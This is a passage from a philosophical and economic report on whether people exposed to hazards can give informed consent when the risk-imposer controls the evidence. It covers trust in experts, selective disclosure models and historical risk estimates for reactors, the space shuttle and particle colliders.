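Philosophers disagree about how far people should set aside their own reasoning when they trust an expert. Linda Zagzebski argues that once a person recognises someone as an authority in some field, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons on the matter. Jennifer Lackey objects that this rule would make people adopt an authority's belief even when it is outrageous. She treats experts as advisers, whose testimony a listener weighs along with whatever else she knows. Lackey's approach is safer with an interested expert. A woman whose well water smells of solvent should not ignore the smell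 because the plant's chemist tells her the water is clean.

Alexander Guerrero calls situations "strategic" when one side knows far more than the other and their interests partly diverge. People in such situations can lose autonomy by overrating the expert. They may also fail to notice that a factual-sounding statement contains a value judgement. If the taxi driver says that the risk of a jump is acceptable, he is judging how much danger is worth accepting to save five minutes, and his passenger may not share that judgement.

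### Choosing an expert without seeing the evidence

The sceptic claims that exposed people have only the risk-imposer's word, but they usually know something about who is speaking. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should decide which of two rival experts to believe, and he proposed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree
- the judgement of people who certify expertise, such as those who award degrees
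- signs of interests or bias
- each expert's track record

This evidence can fail even when nobody hides the data. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2025), in *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, apply it to parents in September 2021, when the British government's vaccine advisory committee had declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccination for all healthy children aged 12 to 15 but the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended it. Most parents could not assess the statistics. The experts on each side had similar credentials and records, either view might have had many supporters, and it was hard to tell how much career or political incentives had affected anyone's judgement.

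Goldman's evidence for judging experts, including the arguments they give, is even weaker when one party holds the data. A listener who cannot follow a dispute about liver enzymes may still notice that one expert answers objections while the other changes the subject, but this works only if somebody knows enough to object. An outside toxicologist without the company's data can ask good questions, and a refusal to answer them is informative. But if the company does answer, she may be unable to show that the answer is false.

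Goldman warned against simply counting the experts who agree, because those who merely follow someone else's opinion may add nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this is not true in general. An example shows that both have a point. Suppose a resident is 80% confident that a company's safety summary is true, and an outside toxicologist endorses the summary without seeing the data. Assume that she endorses every true summary and would catch one false summary in ten. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that the summary is true by

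$$\frac{P(\text{endorses}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{endorses}\mid\text{false})}=\frac{1}{0.9}\approx 1.1,$$

which raises the resident's confidence from 80% to about 82%. If nine more toxicologists would catch only the same errors, their endorsements leave it at 82%.

Expert agreement counts for much more when the experts have worked independently. In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson (2025) replies to Giubilini and colleagues that a consensus built on years of study, experiment and criticism is much stronger evidence than a majority vote. But experts can't build that sort of consensus without first having the evidence.

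Credentials remain largely useful when a company controls the risk information, because the university that trained its chemist is independent of the company. They are evidence that she can run the tests properly, but not that her employer publishes the results. Laypeople can also still see signs of bias, since everybody knows that a manufacturer wants to sell its product. In Goldman's account, a layperson can use such signs to favour the less biased of two experts. But a layperson who has only the company's expert has a reason to doubt the company's estimate of the risk and no better estimate to replace it.

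Track records are most useful where the public can see the outcomes. Passengers do not need an airline's files to learn that one of its planes has crashed. But a plant whose emissions cause cancer twenty years later has no visible record of that harm in the meantime, and the risk of a rare disaster is nearly as hard to judge from a track record. Suppose a company claims that its plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, but the true chance may be 1 in 100. The probability of ten years without a disaster is $0.9999^{10}\approx 0.999$ if the company is right and $0.99^{10}\approx 0.904$ if the chance is 1 in 100. A decade without a disaster therefore favours the company's figure by only about 1.1 to 1.

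Watson thinks indirect signs of expertise, including credentials and track records, become less reliable as the stakes rise. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and recommends giving up Goldman's project, arguing that it will not reliably lead people from doubt to a better justified judgement. Watson advises finding a trusted expert in a neighbouring field who can tell how reliable the specialists are, and otherwise suspending judgement. But someone who suspends judgement about a hazard does not understand it well enough to authorise it.

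### Being trusted and deserving it

So far this report has used "trust" to mean little more than believing what someone says. Annette Baier, in an influential 1986 essay, described trust as accepted vulnerability, in which one person lets another have the power to harm her and expects that he will not want to use it. Dormandy (2020), in *Introduction*, a survey of philosophical work on trust, cites Baier's example of Kant, whose neighbours supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk. They relied on him but did not trust him, and they would have had no reason to feel betrayed if he had overslept.

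Trust also gives the other person some discretion. Someone who trusts a neighbour to water her plants lets him choose when to do it, and hopes he would turn off a running tap. A patient who trusts her doctor to mention whatever matters lets the doctor choose which facts to tell her. She may prefer this, as did Rees's patient, who wanted to manage her condition without certain information. But then she knows she has handed over the choice, and she can take it back. People who live near a factory have made no such arrangement with its owner. If they trust the owner anyway, they are vulnerable both to the hazard and to a false account of it.

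Onora O'Neill's *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002) separates trust from trustworthiness. People may trust a charming liar and avoid a careful doctor. Trust leads people to a correct view of a risk only if the person they trust is honest and competent, so a company that hires a public-relations firm to increase trust in it does not make their consent better informed. O'Neill accepts that an institution may also become more trustworthy without the public trusting it more.

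Some bioethicists have defended informed consent as a way to protect trust, because trust is so useful. Eyal's *Using informed consent to save trust* gives the simplest form of the argument, which is that doctors must obtain informed consent because coercion and deception seriously endanger the trust people need in order to seek treatment, follow advice and join trials. Eyal agrees that trust matters. Many African Americans distrust medicine for reasons that go back to slavery and to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. Eyal thinks this distrust, however understandable, partly explains why African Americans visit doctors less often and take part in less research, to the detriment of their health.

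Eyal nevertheless finds the argument from public trust inadequate. In one of his cases, a patient has refused a beneficial drug, but a nurse could slip it into her drip at night and nobody outside the medical team would ever know. Public trust would be unharmed, but most people think the nurse would act wrongly. One reply is that somebody will occasionally discover such an act, and the public will then suspect that doctors do it all the time. Eyal answers that this reasoning would also prove that a perfectly rational egoist who benefits from other people's trust never cheats them, though sometimes the chance of discovery is low enough for the egoist to gain by cheating.

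Full disclosure can also reduce trust. Eyal imagines an investigator who tells a patient that the experimental operation he recommends will probably make his career and earn him a fortune. The patient may appreciate his candour and still trust him less. A company that discloses risks only to maintain trust therefore has a reason to stop when the facts are frightening or can safely be kept secret. The duty to disclose needs a different basis, such as moral grounds that do not depend on how the audience reacts.

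Giubilini and colleagues argue that experts become more trustworthy by being open about uncertainty, disagreement, and the values behind their advice. They praise the British vaccine committee for acknowledging "considerable uncertainty" about the size of the potential harms to children. The government authorised the vaccine a few days later, partly because it expected vaccination to prevent disruption to schools. That decision included a political judgement about how much certainty was enough. If experts present such a judgement as pure science, the public loses the chance to judge for itself.

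Watson doubts that openness reliably earns trust. When private emails between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia became public, many readers took them as proof of misconduct, although Watson thinks they showed normal scientific behaviour. He adds that people who want to manipulate the public can fake humility and candour. *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* also warns that transparency can backfire, in ways that depend on how it is defined.

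Watson's main claim is that an expert's authority does not depend on whether the public trusts her, just as the prophet Cassandra was right even though nobody believed her. This seems correct, but it does not help people exposed to a risk consent to it. They have to act on what they have reason to believe, and Cassandra's listeners had no reason to believe her.

Popa (2025), in *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research*, thinks the public also wants to know how institutions will settle a disagreement. She asks institutions to consider the views of all relevant scientists, including minorities and people of lower standing, and to look for solutions that meet the public's needs. Institutions may exclude people who fabricate data or who, like the tobacco industry, raise doubts to prevent action. Her proposal is hard to apply when only the company has the evidence, because outside scientists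 don't have what they need to disagree with it. The closest equivalent would be for the company to reveal disagreements among its own staff. A resident who cannot assess a toxicology study can still understand that, say, three of the company's five toxicologists refused to sign it.

### When interest can keep an expert honest

The sceptic's last premise, that the risk-imposer controls the evidence about its own honesty, is often false, because outsiders can see that the risk-imposer would suffer from giving a false reassurance. Dormandy points out that depending on someone's self-interest is reliance, not trust. If a buyer pulls out of a house sale at the last minute, the seller may be annoyed but has no cause to feel betrayed. But well-founded reliance should be enough for informed consent, which requires an adequate grasp of the risks, not a relationship of care.

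One possible source of reliability is shared exposure. Passengers reasonably take comfort from a pilot who is on board the plane, since she would die in the same crash. But her presence tells them less than it may seem to. Let $L$ be the loss that an accident would cause the risk-imposer, let $G$ be its gain from going ahead, and let $p$ be the probability of an accident. If the risk-imposer weighs gains against expected losses, it goes ahead when

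$$pL<G,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p<\frac{G}{L}.$$

A risk-imposer's willingness to share the danger shows only that it believes the probability of disaster, $p$, is below $G/L$, the ratio of its own potential gain to its own potential loss. In Häggström's story, the driver would die along with his passengers, yet he offers to take a 1% risk of death to save five minutes. The head of an AI company would not survive human extinction either, but he may expect wealth or fame if the technology succeeds, and most of the people he exposes to the risk cannot expect either.

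Shared exposure to a risk supports trust best when the risk-imposer faces the same harm as everyone else, gains about as much as they do, and has a similar attitude to risk. It also gives the risk-imposer more reason to be careful than to be truthful. A driver who is happy to take a 1% risk himself has no particular reason to tell his passengers the risk is 1%.

Reputation gives a company a more direct reason to be honest. A company that sells to the same customers for decades may lose all of them if they catch it lying about a danger. Suppose a false reassurance earns it \$10 million and exposure would cost it \$100 million. Lying then pays only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. But if exposure would come twenty years later and the company discounts future losses at 7% a year, the \$100 million loss is worth about \$26 million today. Lying then pays if the chance of exposure is below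 about 39%. A manager who expects to retire before then may not count the loss at all.

According to Kappel, Hardwig concluded that self-interest often would not keep scientists honest, because colleagues detect cheating too rarely and deal with each other too few times. A risk-imposer that holds the data can also make exposure less likely by withholding results. A risk-imposer's concern for its reputation is therefore reassuring mainly where customers return often, harm appears quickly, and outsiders can trace the harm to its source.

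Liability can work even if the company has no returning customers, because a court can order it to pay the people it has hurt. But those people must discover the injury, prove what caused it, and sue while the company still has money. If a company worth \$1 billion could cause \$100 billion of harm, it can pay at most 1% of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to avoid the harm or warn people about it.

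Where these conditions hold, people can have good reason to rely on an interested expert. An airline passenger has never seen the plane's maintenance records, but she knows that the crew are on board, that a crash would be public, and that the airline would lose customers and face lawsuits. She learned this from sources that the airline does not control. The sceptic's last premise is therefore false in her case, and she can adequately understand the risk of flying.

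Irreversible harm weakens most of these grounds for trust. Reputation and liability punish the risk-imposer only after the harm. When customers can recover from a danger that a company lied about, they stop believing the company once they discover the lie, and the next group is better protected. But if the first serious failure kills everyone exposed, or permanently poisons a region's only river, the discovery comes too late to protect anyone from that harm. After a large enough disaster, there may be no customers or claimants left, and no company to pay damages. Shared exposure does not depend on what happens afterwards, but by itself it shows only that the risk-imposer considers the gamble worthwhile.

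Eyal suggests that patients could safely rely on doctors and investigators without understanding every risk if they could easily demand an audit, felt no reluctance to do so, and knew that abuses would lead to severe penalties. The possibility of an audit deters abuse by making discovery more likely. For people exposed to a large and irreversible hazard, someone other than the risk-imposer would have to see the evidence before the activity begins, and those exposed would then have to judge whether to rely on that person.

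## What selective disclosure can tell the people exposed

Even without an outside auditor, people can learn something about a hazard from what a company leaves out. In some conditions, their suspicion is enough to make the company disclose everything it knows. Economists have identified these conditions, but they often don't hold when only one party has studied the hazard.

### Why silence can give a company away

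Suppose five companies run similar plants whose chances of a serious accident each year are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it. Residents know the range but not which plant is which, and the safer they believe a plant is, the less they oppose it. If every company keeps quiet, residents will assume that each plant carries the average risk, 3%. The companies at 1% and 2% therefore gain by publishing. The silent plants then average 4%, so the 3% company gains by publishing too. That raises the silent average to 4.5%, and the 4% company publishes. Only the most dangerous plant is left, and residents can infer from its silence that its figure is 5%. Economists call this unravelling.

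Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the result also holds for a monopolist, which matters because a risk-imposer is often the only company of its kind. In his example, a monopolist sells closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but he may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they can conclude that the box is empty, so he does best to state the true number. More generally, the seller of a good box will never make the same statement as the seller of a bad one, because buyers would then pay a price between the two values, and the seller of the good box could get more by saying exactly what was in it.

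Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of several pieces of data about his product but cannot falsify them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is bad news, so withholding never helps the salesman.

Grossman concluded that disclosure laws are unnecessary where disclosure costs nothing, but he urged "extreme caution" about extending this to cases where it is costly. The unravelling argument relies on several assumptions:

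- The speaker has the facts, and the audience knows that he has them.
- The audience can verify what he says, so he cannot gain by lying.
- Publishing costs him nothing.
- The audience knows what he wants it to believe, and reads silence as bad news.
- The audience's opinion affects him, as when buyers pay less for a box they think is half empty.

Experiments have tested whether real audiences are suspicious enough. Even if they are, the last assumption can fail. For example, residents who cannot close a plant, move away or claim compensation have no way to make its owner regret staying silent.

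The result is weaker, but does not disappear, when publishing hurts the company. Suppose plants have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing hurts a company as much as losing ten points, perhaps because it reveals a trade secret. If all companies below 20 stay silent, residents will rate each silent plant at 10, the average for that group. A company that scores exactly 20 also ends up with 10 if it publishes, since it loses ten points by doing so, which makes 20 the cut-off. Residents can still infer that a silent plant scores below 20, but they cannot tell whether it scores 19 or 1.

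### Claims that nobody can check

Buyers can check a claim about the number of apples in a box by opening it, but residents have no similar way to check a claim that a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year. Grossman suggested warranties for such cases. A lawyer who cannot prove her skill can offer to charge \$1,000 if she loses and \$10,000 if she wins, and clients can draw conclusions about a lawyer who refuses similar terms. Residents can likewise learn about a factory's risk of ordinary accidents from whether the company promises full compensation, but not about its risk of a disaster that would bankrupt the company.

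Without proof or a warranty, the company can only make assertions, which economists call cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a better-informed speaker, addressing a listener whose decision affects them both, in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

Suppose a plant's danger lies anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and residents want to take exactly that many units of precaution. The company wants them to take 10 fewer, because precautions hurt its business. If residents believed exact figures, a company whose danger was 60 would say 50, so they can't believe them. But the company can still inform residents by saying only "low" when the danger is below 70 and "high" when it is above. Residents who hear "low" take 35 units of precaution, the middle of that range, and those who hear "high" take 85. A company at exactly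 70 wants 60 units, which is halfway between 35 and 85, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. Below 70 it prefers to say "low", and above 70 it prefers "high". Residents can therefore believe both words, although "low" covers everything from 0 to 70.

If the company wants $b$ fewer units of precaution than residents do, the number of ranges $N$ that it can credibly distinguish must satisfy

$$2N(N-1)\,b<100.$$

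A company that wants 2 fewer units can distinguish up to five ranges. If it wants 10 fewer, it can distinguish two, and if it wants 25 or more fewer, its statements carry no information. A vague public statement may therefore be the most precise one that people would believe from a company without proof, so vagueness is not always a sign of evasion.

### When nobody knows whether there was a test

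Even if a company could prove its results, residents may not know whether it has any. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold facts whose release would not hurt the business. According to Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, Dye's model shows that a speaker who may or may not have evidence publishes it only if it is good enough. Otherwise he stays silent, and the audience cannot tell whether he has evidence.

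Take the safety scores from 0 to 100 again, with free publication, and suppose that half of all companies have tested their plants. Untested plants average 50. Tested plants that score below some cut-off $t$ stay silent and average $t/2$. A company at the cut-off gains nothing either way, so $t$ must equal the average score of all silent plants:

$$t=\frac{0.5\times 50+0.5\times\frac{t}{100}\times\frac{t}{2}}{0.5+0.5\times\frac{t}{100}}\approx 41.$$

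A company whose plant scored 5 therefore stays silent, and residents who reason perfectly still rate it at 41. The cut-off falls to 24 if 90% of companies have tested, and to 9 if 99% have. It reaches zero only when residents are certain that the company has tested. Companies that have not tested also lose a little, because residents rate them at 41 instead of 50.

A company can exploit the same doubt even when everyone knows it ran a test. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. When he learns that his product is bad, he says nothing, and buyers cannot tell whether he is hiding a bad result or the test was inconclusive.

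A law would help if it required every company to state whether it had tested and whether the test gave a clear answer. A company with a bad result would then have to lie to hide it, and a court can punish a lie more easily than silence.

### Five clean results

Companies often run many tests, and outsiders may know about only some of them. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Each test finds a fault with probability 0.5 if the system is dangerous and 0.05 if it is safe, and the tests are independent. The company announces five tests, runs only those five, and reports that all were clean. The chance that the system is dangerous falls to

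$$\frac{0.2\times 0.5^5}{0.2\times 0.5^5+0.8\times 0.95^5}\approx 0.01.$$

Now suppose the company secretly runs ten tests and publishes five clean results whenever it has at least five. A dangerous system produces that many 62% of the time, and a safe one almost always does. The chance of danger falls only to

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.62}{0.2\times 0.62+0.8\times 1.00}\approx 0.13.$$

The published results are true and look the same in both cases. If the company ran twenty secret tests, even a dangerous system would give it at least five clean results more than 99% of the time, so publishing five would leave the chance of danger at about 20%.

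A company with plenty of data can do better than publishing only clean results. Gao shows that it will drop observations until the rest look like the complete record of a better product. With the error rates above, 1,000 tests of a dangerous system would find about 500 faults. The company could publish the 500 clean results along with 26 of the faults. A reader would see 526 tests with a failure rate of about 5%, the same as a safe system's. A report that includes some failures may therefore still be incomplete.

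### What people need besides true statements

A list of the tests greatly changes what residents can infer from the published results. Suppose they know that the company ran ten tests and could easily have published them all, but it published only five clean results. It would have published a sixth clean result if it had one, so the other five tests must have found faults, and the chance of danger rises to 99.9%. With a list, people also know what to ask. Grossman thought a disclosure law was most useful where a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask".

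A company that writes its list of tests after seeing the results can leave some off. It therefore needs to commit beforehand to publishing whatever the tests find, as drug companies do when they register clinical trials. This also protects companies whose products are safe, because without the commitment a company that admits one fault may look worse than a rival that has hidden several. In ten tests, about 40% of safe systems will show at least one fault by chance. If residents can see that the company has published all ten, the chance that the system is dangerous is 0.8% after nine clean results and one fault, slightly lower than after five clean results out of five.

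Someone who promises to report the tests they announce can still run others privately. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, model a speaker who publicly commits to one experiment, reports it, and may then run others secretly and publish whichever results he likes. In their example, the listener acts more favourably towards the speaker once she puts the probability of the good state above one third, and more favourably still above two thirds. If the announced experiment leaves her estimate at one half, the speaker can privately run a decisive test and mention it only if the result is good. If it leaves her estimate at three quarters, she already does what he wants, and he has no reason to test further. So people have most reason to suspect hidden follow-up tests when the announced result is middling.

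Dai and colleagues find that this suspicion is harmful only if the listener does not know how many extra tests the speaker could run. If she knows the limit, he can run that many, some of them uninformative if he likes, and publish them all to prove that he has hidden nothing. A company that depends on a wind tunnel with room for ten tests a year could do this, but a company that tests software on its own computers probably could not, because outsiders would not know its limit.

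Another remedy is to restrict which results a company may withhold. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, studies a speaker who can prove each result but cannot prove that he has published everything. Under a rule of "continuous disclosure", anyone who publishes a result must also publish all the earlier ones. To show five clean results and nothing else, the company in the example would need its first five tests to be clean. A dangerous system would do this 3% of the time, compared with 62% when the company can choose any five from ten. The company could still hide any later results.

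All these rules depend on somebody noticing when a company breaks them, but detection does not have to be certain to help. In the model from *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999), a firm is willing to publish worse news when investors are more likely to learn whether it has information. Laboratory invoices, numbered test records and the staff who ran the tests can all reveal a missing result, if outsiders can get access to them.

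The same problem affects model cards, the documents in which AI developers describe their models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have incentives to disclose selectively and recommends supplementing the cards with outside audits and community testing. Outsiders can run a missing test themselves on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but testing a closed model depends on the access its developer allows. Audits can also be disclosed selectively. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside evaluations carried out with access to a developer's internal systems, staff and records, points out that the public cannot judge the scope, quality or conclusions of such an evaluation if nobody publishes anything about it.

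### Whether a sceptical audience can correct for selection

Someone might object that none of this matters to a careful audience. Everyone knows that companies prefer to publish good news, so people can discount what they read. The calculation that gave 13% did exactly that. But the right discount depends on facts that the company controls. The same five clean results support very different conclusions:

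| What residents know about the tests | Chance that the system is dangerous |
|---|---|
| The company ran five and published all of them | 1% |
| It ran either five or ten, with equal probability, and shows five clean results whenever it can | 8% |
| It ran ten and shows five clean results whenever it can | 13% |
| It ran twenty and shows five clean results whenever it can | 20% |
| It ran ten and would have published every clean result | 99.9% |

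To choose the right row, residents would have to know how many tests the company ran, or at least how likely each possible number was, and how it decided what to publish. They would also need to know how often each test misses a real fault or raises a false alarm, and whether the tests were independent, since ten versions of one test may all miss the same fault. A company that withholds results will often withhold these details too.

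Discounting is also unfair to honest companies. If a company ran five tests and published them all, residents should put the chance of danger at 1%, but those who think it might have run ten will put it at 8%. Gao finds more generally that scepticism hurts honest speakers with good products and little data, while those with bad products and plenty of data gain by dropping observations. Honest companies therefore have a reason to want a public register of tests, even though it would limit what they could hide.

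Suppose residents somehow learn everything they need and correctly put the chance of danger at 13%. They have not been misled, but they still don't know what the company knows. If the full record showed ten clean results, the chance of danger would be about 0.04%. If it showed five faults, the chance would be 99.9%. The 13% is an average over all the records that would have let the company publish the same five results. A resident who would accept the first system and refuse the second has to give the same answer to both, because she can't tell which one she faces without the missing results.

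## Whether one probability can inform consent to a catastrophe

Suppose a company publishes every test it has run and, because few residents can understand the results, sums them up in one number for how likely its activity is to kill a resident. Someone who has only that number lacks several facts she would want before deciding, even though the number is easy to repeat and looks like a full answer.

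A company might tell the people of a valley that its new dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting. If that is the chance per year, the chance over fifty years is about 1 in 200. The figure may be an average for the whole valley, even though a burst would drown only the lower village. Residents also can't tell from it whether a smaller dam, or a year spent strengthening the foundations, would remove most of the danger.

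A single probability also doesn't show how sure the engineers are. They may all agree on 1 in 10,000 because that is how often the valley gets a flood big enough to break the dam. Or half may think the dam is perfectly safe while the other half suspect a fault in the rock that would make the chance 1 in 5,000. The average is the same, but in the second case drilling into the rock could settle the question, and residents would have a good reason to insist on it before they agreed. Bates's contest essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gave 1.6% as the best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but Bates preferred to show the whole distribution because the uncertainty spanned several orders of magnitude.

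### When the safety argument is wrong

Any such figure also depends on somebody's reasoning, which may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters when the stated risk is very small. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and let $A$ mean that the argument for safety is sound. The experts who write a safety report can give at most $P(X\mid A)$, the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. The people exposed need $P(X)$, which is

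$$P(X)=P(A)\,P(X\mid A)+P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid \neg A).$$

Suppose the experts put the risk at one in a billion. Their argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and she thinks that even then the chance of catastrophe would be one in a thousand. For her,

$$P(X)=0.999\times 10^{-9}+10^{-3}\times 10^{-3}\approx 10^{-6}.$$

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the experts refined their calculation and announced a risk of one in a trillion, her answer would hardly change.

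A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is probably not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals, which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. They concede that physicists may make fewer mistakes, but mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric.

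The weak point of the calculation is $P(X\mid\neg A)$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. If the reader had put it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, her total would have been two in a billion, barely above the official one in a billion. The formula is therefore useful for questioning the official figure rather than replacing it. Anyone who accepts one in a billion must also believe that the danger would be tiny even if the experts had made a mistake, and the reader can ask them why she should believe that.

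A flaw in a middling risk estimate could just as well mean that the experts had overstated the risk, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by no more than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, because no plausible mechanism connects the two and keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the experts' estimate at face value, the risk in the example is about one in ten million, a hundred times what the experts estimated.

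They set deliberate fraud aside, but someone relying on an interested party cannot. For her, $A$ must also mean that the company left out no result that would have changed the answer. If she thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that it left one out, and keeps her other figure, her total rises to about 1 in 50,000. Better engineering calculations can't reduce that much, so she needs evidence about whether the company withheld results.

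### Bombs, reactors and shuttles

In the 1940s physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic explosion might set off an unstoppable chain reaction in the air or the oceans. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the analysis in a report dated 1946, the year after the first bomb test. They found that such a reaction was unreasonable to expect. But in their final sentence, which Häggström quotes, they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the terms of the formula, they thought the risk was zero if their argument was correct, but they worried a little that it was wrong.

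The Manhattan Project physicists who studied whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere gave no probability, and *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) says none can be derived from their results. The public nonetheless got a number in 1959, when the writer Pearl Buck reported an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the project. According to her, he had decided to stop if the chance of global catastrophe was above three in a million, and the calculations had come out slightly lower. When Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

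If Bethe was right, Compton's figure overstated the danger. It also came from the person who had decided how much danger everyone else should bear. Kent found no sign that readers in 1959 objected, but they had no way of knowing that the figure wasn't based on a calculation.

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the chance of a major reactor accident for the Reactor Safety Study. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he proposed combining the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures, which nobody had done for a reactor before. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, released the final version in October 1975. In its press release, the NRC put the chance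 that someone living near a plant would be killed in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year.

Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings, especially about the study's Executive Summary, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised Rasmussen's method. It could not tell whether his probabilities were too high or too low, but it thought that he had "greatly understated" the error bounds. He had too little data on many failures and no good way to quantify common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. Outside experts had struggled to follow his reasoning, and his staff had evaded some of their best criticisms. Lewis told the NRC that the Executive Summary did not summarise the study. He thought it was written as a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks.

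In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the agency was withdrawing its endorsement of the Executive Summary and did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable. The admission is easier to believe because, as The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* pointed out, the Carter administration was then trying to speed up the approval of new plants.

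The NRC still let its staff use Rasmussen's techniques to compare designs or rank possible accidents, presumably because an error that affects both sides of a comparison does less harm. It also began including the Lewis group's criticisms with every copy of the study it distributed. For the three years before that, anyone wondering whether to accept a local reactor had the NRC's assurance that the study was "objective and meaningful".

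The space shuttle is a rare case in which such figures can be checked against events. *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official inquiry's report, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. For a failure of the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers 1 in 300, and the managers above them 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

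The managers did not base their number on the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. As with the risk of dystocia in Nadine Montgomery's case, whoever chose which event to count could make the danger look small.

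NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight was right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was right. This comparison may favor the engineers, because Feynman was writing after the first loss. But for the 110 flights after *Challenger*, the engineers' figure implied a 67% chance of at least one more loss, and the managers' figure implied about 1 in 900.

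Feynman thought the worst effect of the low official figure was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly "as if it had attained the safety of an ordinary airliner". He believed that Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher who was among the dead, was closer to knowing the true risk than NASA's management would have people think, but if she was, she had not learned it from the official figure. A passenger who heard both estimates might not have known which to believe, but she would have known that the people who built the machine disagreed about the risk by a factor of a thousand, which is surely material information.

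### A small chance of destroying the Earth

Shuttle flights failed often enough to produce a record of failures. Nobody can build up such a record for the destruction of the planet, so any estimate of its probability depends on argument.

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that a collision might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the nuclei around it until it had consumed the Earth. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to assess the danger. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay might have benefited CERN, the European laboratory, so Brookhaven had a reason to want a quick answer. The panel concluded that theory "firmly excluded" a catastrophe and saw no reason to wait.

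The panel also made an argument that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years, causing some collisions like those at the collider, and the Moon is still there. A second group of physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, based their estimate on the observed rate of supernovae, since a strangelet swept into a star would destroy it visibly. They concluded that the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten years of operation was below 2 in 100 million.

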